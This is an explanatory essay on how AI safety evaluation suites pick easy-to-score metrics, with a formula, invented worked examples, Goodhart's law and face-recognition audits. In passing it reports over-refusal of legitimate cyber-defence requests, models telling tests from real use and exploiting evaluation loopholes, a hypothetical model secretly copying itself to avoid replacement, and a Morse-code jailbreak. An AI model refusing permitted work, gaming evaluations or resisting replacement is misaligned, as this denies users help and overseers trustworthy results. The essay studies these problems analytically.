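# Metric selection bias in AI safety evaluation: what is easy to measure and what has to be decided

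## What an AI safety evaluation suite is and which decisions it informs

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI system might cause harm. Most evaluations today examine large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies test their own models, and universities and government institutes run further tests. Because one test covers little, testers combine several into an *evaluation suite*, which they run on one system and report jointly to inform a decision, such as whether to release the system to the public.

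### One test from prompt to decision

HELM Safety is a public leaderboard that ranks language models on five sets of test questions. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited it in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* and described its workings in enough detail for a reader to follow one test from start to finish.

The test starts with a prompt. HarmBench, one of the five sets, holds 400 prompts meant to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. About half ask for something harmful directly, a quarter wrap the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. The model's output may be compliance, a refusal, or something in between. A grader then turns this output into a mark. HELM Safety uses two other language models as graders. Each marks the output on a five-point scale, and the suite averages their marks.

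Averaging again over all the prompts gives the model's HarmBench score. HELM Safety then combines this score with those from the other four sets into one number, so a reader can no longer tell whether a model lost points for explaining a cyberattack or for reciting a protected text. Stewart and colleagues found that a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could not explain which of 81 models passed which HarmBench prompts. Their best statistical model with a single trait predicted held-out answers with an error of 0.322, against 0.258 for a model with a separate trait for each of the three kinds of prompt. On three of the other sets, nearly every model passed nearly every item, so those sets barely separate one model from another.

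The last two steps happen outside the suite. Someone puts the score in a report, often a model card (the document a developer publishes alongside a model), and someone else reads the report and makes a decision. Stewart and colleagues say benchmark scores already influence model cards, pre-deployment evaluations and procurement guidelines.

### Who or what does the grading

The simplest grader is exact match, in which a program compares the output with a stored answer. A program can also check what a system did, which is useful for testing agents (language models that act through software tools). Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the program checks the database for a reservation. For answers with no fixed form, testers have another language model grade them against written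 criteria, as HELM Safety does, or ask a human expert.

Anthropic's guide describes the tradeoffs of each grading method. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they mark good answers wrong when they take an unexpected form. Model graders can handle open-ended text, but their marks vary from run to run and need checking against human marks. Human experts give the best judgements but are slow and expensive. The guide is written for people who build products, but safety testers with a budget face the same tradeoffs.

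Researchers tend to use scoring methods that are easy to run. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks (standard tests that many groups run on many models) from leading conferences. Of these, 81.3% used exact match for at least part of the scoring, 13.0% used human ratings, and only 1.8% used human ratings alone. The benchmarks cover every kind of ability, not just safety. Model graders were used in 17.1% of them, a share that has probably grown since the sample ended in 2024.

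### Metrics, constructs and proxies

A *metric* is a rule that turns observations into a number, and different rules can give very different pictures of the same agent. If an agent succeeds at a task on 75% of its attempts, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is about 42%, as Anthropic calculates, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98%. The first figure is more relevant to a customer who wants reliability, but the second is more relevant if the task is breaking into a computer and the attacker can keep trying.

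A *construct* is the property a test is meant to capture, such as safety, persuasiveness or mathematical reasoning. Testers can't measure a construct directly, so they use a *proxy*, a metric that stands in for it. Bean and colleagues give the example of the benchmark GSM8K. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and its proxy is the share of grade-school word problems on which the model's final answer matches the stored one. Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that driving exams are proxies too, and people can pass one and still drive badly. She also asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions test geography, but a right answer to the second is much weaker evidence of knowledge.

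*Construct validity* is the degree to which a metric measures what its makers claim it measures. It looks weak for BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that models' accuracy rankings on BBQ resemble their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. A better BBQ score may therefore reflect better reasoning rather than less social bias.

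A common proxy for safety is the refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. It is easy to compute because a program can search the output for common refusal phrases. But a model can also refuse people it should help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found refusals in 12.2% of 2,390 conversations from an officially sanctioned cyber-defence competition, where every request was legitimate. The most safety-focused of the three models studied refused most often, at 19.5%. Vocabulary explained much of this. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

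A model can also refuse fewer harmful requests without helping attackers more. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) put explicitly harmful requests to GPT-6-Luna and to DrugAgent, a research agent running on that model. Refusals fell from 46.0% for the model alone to 8.7% for the agent. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%. About nine in ten of the agent's replies neither refused the request nor helped an attacker. Someone who tracked only the refusal rate would have concluded that the agent was less safe.

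Testers want to know whether a model refuses the right requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this with protein-design prompts in groups of three, which ask for the same work on a harmless, a borderline and a dangerous protein. On identical prompts, the refusal rates of 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the risk levels apart but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Half of the leading models also gave hedged, partial help on the most dangerous proteins, which a simple count of refusals misses. The paper is a company preprint that used language models as graders, so the exact ranks warrant some caution, but they aren't needed to show that refusal rate alone is a poor measure of whether a model refuses the right requests.

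Some testers now report two numbers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), for example, reports how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it produces unsafe content in response to harmful ones. Reporting both is an improvement, but both are still proxies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes such scores as proxies of a proxy, because test-makers first reduce safety to a list of prompts and then reduce the answers to a score.

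### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Safety tests can measure a system's capabilities, its tendencies or its safeguards. A capability test measures what the system can do at its best, such as whether it can plan a cyberattack. A tendency (or "propensity") test measures what it does without being told to. The results of these two tests can easily differ. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that is able to explain how to make a biological weapon but doesn't do so. A safeguard test, such as HarmBench, measures what gets past the protections a developer has put around a model, with the tester acting as an attacker.

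A release decision needs all of this. Capabilities show how severe the harm could be, but according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), judging how likely it is also requires assessing the system's tendency to use them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that testers have nevertheless concentrated on capabilities, and offers some evidence that tendencies can be measured. Among systems of similar ability, differences in traits such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in task performance.

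Testers usually measure a model's tendencies with a questionnaire that describes a situation in a few sentences and asks the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that the answers predict how the model would behave as an agent. In their illustration, the questionnaire tells the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it can secretly copy itself. A working agent in that position would receive a stream of chat about lunch, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about a software update, and would have to work out that the update meant its own replacement. It would also have many more options than yes and no. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open. They suspect that testers use questionnaires because they are practical, but that doesn't make the answers a reliable guide to how agents behave.

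Safeguard tests have a different weakness, since they cover only the attacks someone has thought of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered after the system's release. It concludes more generally that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

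### Who decides, and how much the results count

Test results can inform decisions about whether to train a model further, let the company's own staff use it, release it, restrict who may use it and for what, or later withdraw it. The choice whether to build such a system in the first place comes before all of these.

Developers make most of these decisions themselves, but many have partly limited their own discretion by publishing a *safety framework*, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. These frameworks usually describe *capability thresholds*, levels of capability that require stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds when it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced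 the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. These counts are as of December 2025 and may change, because companies revise their frameworks often.

Governments mostly influence developers' safety decisions indirectly. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that sets out how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to sort risks into tiers. METR quotes the code's conditions, which are that the tiers must be based on capabilities, may also consider tendencies, and must be "measurable". Rules like these oblige a company to have a procedure, which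 the company then applies itself. Government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute test models and report their findings, but the developer normally decides whether to release them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, concludes that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to write parts of it into law.

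Within that arrangement, the tests do affect what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because earlier tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests could not settle whether the extra safeguards were enough or whether the companies should have held the models back. Most frameworks leave room for judgement on these questions. METR found that only two of the twelve companies, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

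Trust in the results has not grown along with their use. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the weaknesses of such testing, warns against treating benchmark results alone as assurance for policy decisions.

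Better tests would ease that worry, but not a second one about how tests are chosen for a suite. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a manual for people who build applications on Claude, tells readers to automate grading when possible and to prefer many automatically graded questions to fewer graded by hand. Its example of a bad safety criterion is "safe outputs", and its good version is that a content filter flags fewer than 0.1% of 10,000 outputs as toxic. This is sensible advice for somebody launching a customer-service bot, but the good version covers much less than the bad one and leaves out what no filter can score. That gap is a problem of *content validity*, one of the standard checks on any test, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as whether an evaluation covers the full construct "or only an easily measurable subset".

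Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at changing people's minds. An evaluation suite can measure how often the model succeeds, how often it refuses to write propaganda, and how many attacks get past its safeguards. The company, or a government, still has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it, or stop making such models. Because tests are chosen partly for how easy they are to score, the suite may leave out other factors that matter to this decision, such as who would use the model and against whom, how it would affect public debate, and whether people want machines with this skill at all.

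## Metric selection bias defined and told apart from related errors

Statisticians would recognise a form of selection bias in a suite that leaves out factors because they are hard to score. Selection bias is the error that arises when the items in a sample differ systematically from the items outside it. For example, a telephone poll that reaches mostly retired people will give a wrong estimate of how a country intends to vote, however carefully the pollster counts the answers.

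*Metric selection bias* is the systematic error in a decision that results from choosing which considerations to evaluate by how easy they are to score. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. The *underlying decision* is whether to develop a capability, release it, restrict it or do without it. An *unmeasured consideration* is anything that bears on this decision but has no metric in the evaluation suite.

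### The error as a formula

Suppose someone must choose between options A and B. The weight $w_i$ is how much consideration $i$ matters, and the weights sum to 1. The difference $d_i$ is A's score on that consideration minus B's. The indicator $m_i$ is 1 if the suite measures the consideration and 0 if it doesn't.

Now treat the weights as probabilities, so that $E[d]$ stands for the weighted average of the differences, $\sum w_i d_i$. This is the true average difference between the options. A reader of the suite can average only over the measured considerations, which gives $\sum w_i m_i d_i / \sum w_i m_i$, or $E[md]/E[m]$. The error is the gap between the two averages:

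$$\frac{E[md]}{E[m]} - E[d] = \frac{E[md] - E[m]\,E[d]}{E[m]}$$

$$= \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m,d)}{E[m]}$$

The second line follows because the covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. $E[m]$ is the share of the total weight that the suite covers. When A compares better with B on the measured considerations than on the unmeasured ones, the covariance is positive and the suite makes A look better than it is.

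The algebra comes from survey statistics. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived it for polls, where the items are people and $m$ records whether a person answered. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, use the same form. Both papers weight every person equally, and neither deals with considerations in a decision. The derivation still holds with unequal weights, since no step requires equal ones.

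A nonzero covariance in one decision is an error. It becomes a bias if the covariance tends to have the same sign across decisions, and there is some reason to expect this with AI. Much of what a new system does well, such as finishing tasks cheaply, shows up within a single session, while its effects on friendships or public life may take years to appear. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a similar ordering for systems that recommend content, where advertising revenue is straightforward to measure, the quality of users' engagement is costly to measure, and the well-being of a community is extremely hard to measure. But this doesn't establish a pattern. Some benefits, such as comfort to a lonely user, are also hard to measure, and leaving them out would make a new system look worse than it is.

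### A worked example

A hypothetical company runs a companion chatbot and has two options. Option A is to replace the current model with a new one, built to change users' habits, for instance to get them to exercise more. Option B is to keep the current model. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1. Higher is always better, so a high score for cost means the option is cheap, and a low score for reversibility means the company could not easily undo the effects.

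| Consideration | In the suite? | Weight | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Yes | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Yes | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cost | Yes | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Users' autonomy over years | No | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Displaced human relationships | No | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Reversibility | No | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

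The weighted scores for the three measured rows add up to 0.30 for A and 0.19 for B, so the company would build the new model. The totals for all six rows are 0.43 for A and 0.71 for B, so it should keep the current one.

The formula accounts for the whole gap between the measured and true average differences. The suite covers 0.35 of the weight, and the measured rows contribute 0.11 to the difference between the options. The true average difference is 0.43 − 0.71 = −0.28. The covariance is therefore 0.11 − 0.35 × (−0.28) = 0.208, and dividing it by 0.35 gives 0.594. Direct calculation gives the same gap, since the average difference over the measured considerations is 0.11/0.35 = 0.314, which is 0.594 above −0.28.

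The opposite signs in the last column are invented, like everything else in the table, but they aren't far-fetched. The new model's task is to change what its users do. As it gets better at this, it may take over more of the choices that users would otherwise make for themselves, so it could score high on task success and low on autonomy.

### Why more testing does not remove the error

Companies that doubt their results often run more tests, which doesn't reduce this bias because the formula doesn't include the number of prompts. If the company in the example used 100,000 prompts instead of 100, it would know A's task success very precisely, but $m$ for autonomy would still be 0.

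Meng writes the error as the product of three factors. The first is the correlation between an item's value and whether it gets recorded. The second is $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, where $f$ is the share of the population in the data. The third is the standard deviation of the values. In the companion example, where $f$ is the measured share of the weight, the factors are about 0.95, 1.36 and 0.46, and their product is again 0.594. The correlation is so high because A is ahead on every measured consideration and behind on every unmeasured one.

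The correlation is tiny in real polls, but it still greatly reduces their accuracy. Meng estimated it at about −0.005 for supporters of Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 American election, meaning they were very slightly less likely to report their choice. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. A pollster who didn't know this would calculate a very narrow margin of error around the wrong figure. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 election, shows that if a poll reaches a fixed share of the population and the correlation stays the same, the error measured in conventional standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size.

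Pollsters at least find out how wrong they were when officials count the votes. They can't find out from the poll itself, because it has data only from people who answered and can't show how they differ from people who didn't. Likewise, an evaluation suite includes only considerations that have a metric, so studying its scores can't show how a model would have done on the considerations that were left out.

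Reweighting, the pollster's usual remedy, doesn't work well for metric selection bias. Pollsters who reach too few young people can count each young respondent more heavily. Kim and Wang's version of this requires, among other things, outside information about the population and some chance for every kind of member to enter the sample. A consideration that nobody can score has no such chance, so the company could double the weight on refusals and still learn nothing about autonomy.

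Measuring more considerations can help because it changes $m$ itself, but adding only some of the missing ones may not be enough. Suppose the company finds a sound metric for displaced relationships and adds it to the suite. The measured share of the weight rises from 0.35 to 0.55 and the error falls from 0.594 to about 0.33, but Option A still comes out ahead by 0.05.

### When the omission does no harm

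Every evaluation leaves things out, and most omissions don't matter. Rearranging the formula shows when they do. With $f$ again as the measured share of the weight, the error equals $1-f$ times the gap between the average difference on the measured considerations and the average difference on the unmeasured ones. The error is small if either the unmeasured share or the gap is small.

The first factor is small when the unmeasured considerations carry little weight. If they made up 10% of the total in the companion example instead of 65%, with the same average differences, A would be better by 0.22, and choosing by the suite's results would lead to the right option.

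The second is small when each option does about as well on the unmeasured considerations as on the measured ones. The suite also picks the right winner, though it exaggerates the margin, when the options don't differ on anything unmeasured. For example, a company might be choosing between two versions of a customer-service bot, one of which answers faster, when both have the same effect on users' autonomy, probably none. Meng insists that data have high or low quality only for a particular purpose, and the same is true of suites. A suite that works well for choosing between two versions of a companion chatbot can be a poor guide to whether the company should offer companions at all.

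Anyone who assumes that measured and unmeasured considerations move together should check that this holds for the kind of system being evaluated. Success at the task is a fair sign that a spreadsheet program's user is better off, but it is a weaker sign for a product whose task is to change the user.

### Poor construct validity and test contamination

Metrics can also mislead when nothing is missing, because a metric with poor construct validity measures its construct inaccurately. Suppose the company did include users' autonomy in its suite, by asking users whether they feel free to make their own choices. People whom a chatbot has steered skilfully may well say yes. If the suite covered everything else too, $m$ would be 1 throughout, the covariance would be 0 and there would be no metric selection bias, yet the decision could still be wrong. In the original example, by contrast, the three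 metrics may be perfectly accurate and the error comes entirely from the missing rows. Meng makes the same distinction for polls. His formula holds only if people's recorded answers are true, and he treats false answers as a separate and much harder problem.

Metric selection bias is easiest to confuse with poor content validity when the construct is as broad as "safety". A suite that tests only the easy parts of safety has poor content validity because it doesn't cover its construct. Metric selection bias is judged against the decision the suite is meant to inform. A suite could cover every aspect of safety and still leave out whether people want the product, which the decision may also depend on.

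Test contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model may do well by recall. *EvalSafetyGap* cites surveys which warn that such scores can overstate how well a model handles new material. Even a good test can be contaminated by accident. For example, a developer may collect web text that happens to include a good biology test, which raises the model's score although nobody was trying to raise it. The remedy is to write new questions or keep the questions secret. The benchmark LiveBench, for example, draws on recent sources for this reason. New questions on the same subjects would not help the companion company, because its problem is with subjects on which it has no questions.

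### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law describes what happens to a metric once people act on it. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) thought people were using the term for several different failures, and distinguished four.

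In the *regressional* variant, the metric equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a team that drafts basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates will usually not be the best. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate who scores two points above average on the metric is on average only one point above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as the easiest to allow for, because a careful reader can discount high scores by the expected share of noise.

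The harm from noise depends on its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed noise causes only the mild version of the problem. But if very large errors are common enough, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so options with higher scores in that group tend to be worse.

The *extremal* variant occurs when selection leads to cases unlike those where people observed the link between metric and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds their range. The relation between readings and storm damage in ordinary weather then cannot be used to predict damage in the worst storms. An AI counterpart might be a satisfaction score that tracks real benefit among ordinary chatbots but not for one that is exceptionally good at pleasing people.

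In the *causal* variant, someone changes the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers during training. Informative answers may be longer, so length correlates with quality, and the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training would then produce longer answers that are no better.

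The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding them.

Campbell's law is close to this last variant. The American psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more subject the indicator is to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. The point about distortion goes beyond Goodhart's law. For example, an AI company might pay its safety team a bonus for finishing tests on time. The figure stays accurate because the team reports its times honestly, but the team drops the slow investigations that used to find the worst problems. Even if managers know this and allow for it when they decide on a release, the indicator has still distorted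 the team's work.

Goodhart's law can operate without any such distortion. Suppose a company tests a hundred versions of a model and releases the top scorer. The test is valid and secret, it covers everything that matters, and nobody has tried to game it. The released version will still tend to score lower on a second test, because part of its first score was luck.

Metric selection bias doesn't require optimization pressure, since the companion company would go wrong even if it had never tuned a model to its tests. But pressure can make the omission much worse, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show mathematically. They model a machine that changes the world to increase a proxy covering only some of the attributes people care about. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute means less of another. If the process converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends up at its lowest possible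 level, because as long as one is above its minimum, the machine can raise its score by shifting resources from that attribute to a measured one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the final state may not be bad, but they prove that it must be under certain conditions. Roughly, people are certain to end up worse off if the missing attributes can fall far enough and no achievable gain elsewhere can make up for an unlimited loss of one of them. In their example of a content recommender, the designers optimise advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out content diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. A company that uses its evaluation suite only to measure its models overlooks whatever the suite omits, while one that also trains its models to do well on the suite may reduce it.

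All of these errors can produce good scores followed by a bad outcome, so the outcome alone doesn't identify the cause. *EvalSafetyGap* makes this point about the four Goodhart variants, each of which requires evidence of its own mechanism. Evidence of metric selection bias would be a consideration that had no metric, mattered to the decision, and weighed against the conclusion the scores supported.

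### The McNamara fallacy

In a 1971 speech to marketing executives, the American opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich described a four-step way of thinking that leads to this bias. He named it after Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense who had tried to manage the Vietnam War by numbers. People first measure what is easy to measure, which Yankelovich thought acceptable as far as it goes. They then disregard what they can't easily measure, or give it an arbitrary number. Next they presume it isn't very important, and finally they deny that it exists.

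The McNamara fallacy is a mistake in reasoning, whereas metric selection bias is an error in the resulting decision, and either can occur without the other. Every member of a release committee might believe that users' autonomy matters a great deal, and so avoid the fallacy, but their decision will still be biased if the committee's form has boxes only for test scores. Conversely, an office manager might choose between two printers on price and speed alone and insist that nothing else about printers is real. The manager has committed the fallacy but will still choose the right printer if the two are alike in every other way.

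The bias needs a different remedy from the fallacy. Persuading people that unmeasured things are important would correct the fallacy, but it would not help the committee, whose members already believe this and have nowhere to record it.

### Whether there is a true average to miss

The definition above compares the suite's average with a "true" one, and a sceptic can object that no true average exists. A poll can be checked against the election result, but nobody can count up the value of users' autonomy in the same way. The weight of 0.25 and the scores of 0.2 and 0.8 in the example are made up. Yankelovich himself considered it artificial and misleading to give arbitrary numbers to things that are hard to measure, as the table does.

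This objection is partly right. The figure of 0.594 means nothing without the weights and scores that produced it, and two people who care about different things will disagree about how biased the same suite is. A claim of metric selection bias therefore always depends on someone's view of what matters. The formula also assumes that considerations add up, which they may not. A cheap and effective companion would reach more people and might therefore displace more friendships.

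But the objection applies to the suite's average as much as to the full one. The suite's average also has weights, and it gives every unmeasured consideration a weight of zero. If 0.25 for autonomy is arbitrary, so is 0, and hardly anyone who thought about the question would defend 0. The weights on the measured considerations are judgements too, since no test shows that refusing harmful requests matters one and a half times as much as cost.

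A decision-maker also often doesn't need exact weights. If the company halved all three unmeasured weights in the example and then rescaled all six to sum to 1, B would still be ahead, by 0.13. A large enough cut would put A ahead, and a break-even analysis can find the point where that happens. People who disagree about the exact weights may still agree on which side of that point the weights fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result requires no weights for the missing attributes, because the machine drives those attributes to their minimum however much or little anyone cares about them.

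The objection is stronger against people who want to put every consideration on one scale. Someone may believe that no company should sell a product that takes over its users' choices, whatever the gains. For that person, autonomy rules out option A before any averaging starts, so the formula doesn't apply. But a suite that leaves out autonomy would mislead that person at least as badly as it would mislead someone who averages.

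## Whether a system works well and whether it should exist

People may ask at least three questions about an AI system: how efficiently it does its task, including its speed, cost and mistakes; how much harm it can do, by accident or through deliberate misuse; and whether anyone should have the capability at all. Someone who believes that no company should sell a product, whatever its benefits, is raising the third question, which most tests don't address.

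Cameras that recognise faces in a football crowd raise all three questions. Researchers can test how often the cameras match a face to the right name, and estimate how many innocent fans the police would stop because of wrong matches. Even with both figures, a city would still have to decide whether its police should be able to name everyone who goes to a match. People who agree on the figures could still disagree about the cameras, because some want the police to have that power and others fear it.

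### The argument that scores alone do not settle the decision

An evaluation suite, on this view, can help with efficiency and harm but cannot answer the question about existence. The argument runs as follows:

1. A score describes how a system behaves under test conditions.
2. The underlying decision also depends on the system's purpose, the consent of the people it affects, who gains and who loses, the alternatives, whether anyone can reverse the effects, and what others will do.
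3. No score fixes how much weight these considerations deserve.

Therefore scores alone do not settle the underlying decision.

The football cameras show why the considerations in the middle of the argument matter. Police could use the same cameras to find a lost child or to list who attended a political rally. Fans can avoid the scan only by staying at home. The club gets shorter queues, while a fan the system misidentifies may be locked in a cell for the afternoon. Extra stewards might do the job instead. The city could take the cameras down later, but it couldn't recall copies of the face database. If every other city buys the cameras, one city's refusal protects fewer people.

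Developers can also test a system outside the laboratory, by running trials with real users and monitoring it after release. The results often correct a laboratory figure. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tool that the American health-software company Epic released in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed a score between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool, and in 2021 researchers measured its score at 0.63. But monitoring covers only the conditions that have occurred so far, and its results arrive after the decision to release the system.

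### Whether everything else could be measured

The management consultant Douglas Hubbard would object to calling purpose, consent and the rest unmeasurable. In *How to Measure Anything*, he argues that anything that matters must make an observable difference, and that people can measure whatever they can observe in larger or smaller amounts. The measurement needn't be exact, because Hubbard counts any observation that reduces uncertainty as a measurement. A city could survey fans about the cameras, estimate who gains and loses, and work out what it would cost to remove them.

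Hubbard's position is a good reason to measure more, but not to trust a suite that hasn't done so. Even if a consideration is measurable in principle, it doesn't affect a suite's scores until the suite measures it.

Consent is also hard to reconcile with the view that all these considerations are consequences. Suppose a survey finds that 95% of fans accept the cameras. The survey doesn't show whether that entitles the club to scan the other 5%. More data won't end the disagreement between philosophers who would answer by comparing the effects of scanning and not scanning and those who would insist that a person's refusal counts whatever the effects.

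The argument can hold even if Hubbard is right and every consideration is a measurable consequence, because someone would still have to decide how many shorter queues make up for one wrongful arrest.

### An audit that improved face analysis

Measurement can do a lot before it reaches this limit. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three commercial programs that label faces in photographs as male or female. Most faces in the two existing benchmarks they examined had lighter skin (79.6% in one and 86.2% in the other), so they built a new one from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels on a six-point scale, and they then compared error rates for four groups.

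| Program | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program failed about one time in five for darker-skinned women and never for lighter-skinned men, but a customer who saw only the first column would have thought it failed about one time in sixteen. Lower-quality photographs from some of the African parliaments could have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were about as sharp as the European ones. They found much the same pattern.

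MIT Technology Review's *Making face recognition less biased doesn’t make it less scary* (2019) reports that when Buolamwini retested the three programs, all had improved on darker-skinned women, and Microsoft's error rate for this group had fallen below 2%. She also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Their error rates were 31 and 23 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. This comparison suggests that the three companies improved their programs because the audit had named them, though nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored a year earlier.

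Labelling gender is also easier than recognising a particular person, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. Some of these produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

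### A face-recognition system that makes no mistakes

Better accuracy did not satisfy people who objected to how customers used face recognition. MIT Technology Review mentions reports that Amazon had pitched its system to the US immigration authorities and that China used the technology to track dissidents. A more accurate system would serve such customers better. Buolamwini and Gebru had noted that accountability should include mechanisms for consent and redress, which their paper did not focus on.

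If a face-recognition system never made a mistake, nobody would go to jail because of a false match, and no group would suffer more errors than another. The objections to what people can do with a correct match would remain, and some would become stronger. A government that wanted the names of everyone at a demonstration would get a complete list, whereas a faulty system would leave some demonstrators unidentified and let others plausibly deny that they were there.

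Every real system makes errors, but that doesn't matter here because the thought experiment is only a way to sort objections, not a prediction. It shows that the two sides would no longer be arguing about accuracy if the system were perfect. It doesn't show that the perfect system should not exist, since the same system would find every lost child who passed a camera, and someone might reasonably think this worth the danger.

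It also supports the premise about weights. In the companion-chatbot example, a higher score was always better. With face recognition, a lower error rate counts in favour of a system that searches for lost children, but against the same system when a government uses it to track its critics. The error rate doesn't show how much weight it should get, or even whether that weight should be positive or negative.

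Three of these companies later limited their face-recognition sales for reasons that had little to do with new test results. In June 2020, during protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its system for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. By then, IBM and Microsoft had greatly improved their scores on the Gender Shades test.

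European law also treats the use of face recognition separately from its accuracy. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has let police use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The act also sets rules on accuracy and test data for developers, which cover many other biometric systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that these rules were due in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027.

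### Thresholds that people agree in advance

A score can seem to settle a decision when people have agreed beforehand what to do at a given level. Drink-driving limits are an example. In 2014 Scotland lowered its limit from 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood to 50, while England kept its limit at 80. A driver with a reading of 60 could then drive legally in England but not in Scotland, because the two legislatures had weighed safety against convenience differently.

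This is a narrow exception to the claim that no score fixes the weights. The reading settles the case only because a legislature has already made the value judgement. It also settles only what the legislature had in mind, so a sober driver who is falling asleep passes the test. Developers' safety frameworks also contain some thresholds that trigger a halt. Crossing one can settle whether to stop if the people who wrote it considered everything that matters. A score below the threshold doesn't settle whether to go ahead unless someone has also decided that nothing else could count against the system.

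### Why British auditors may not question policy

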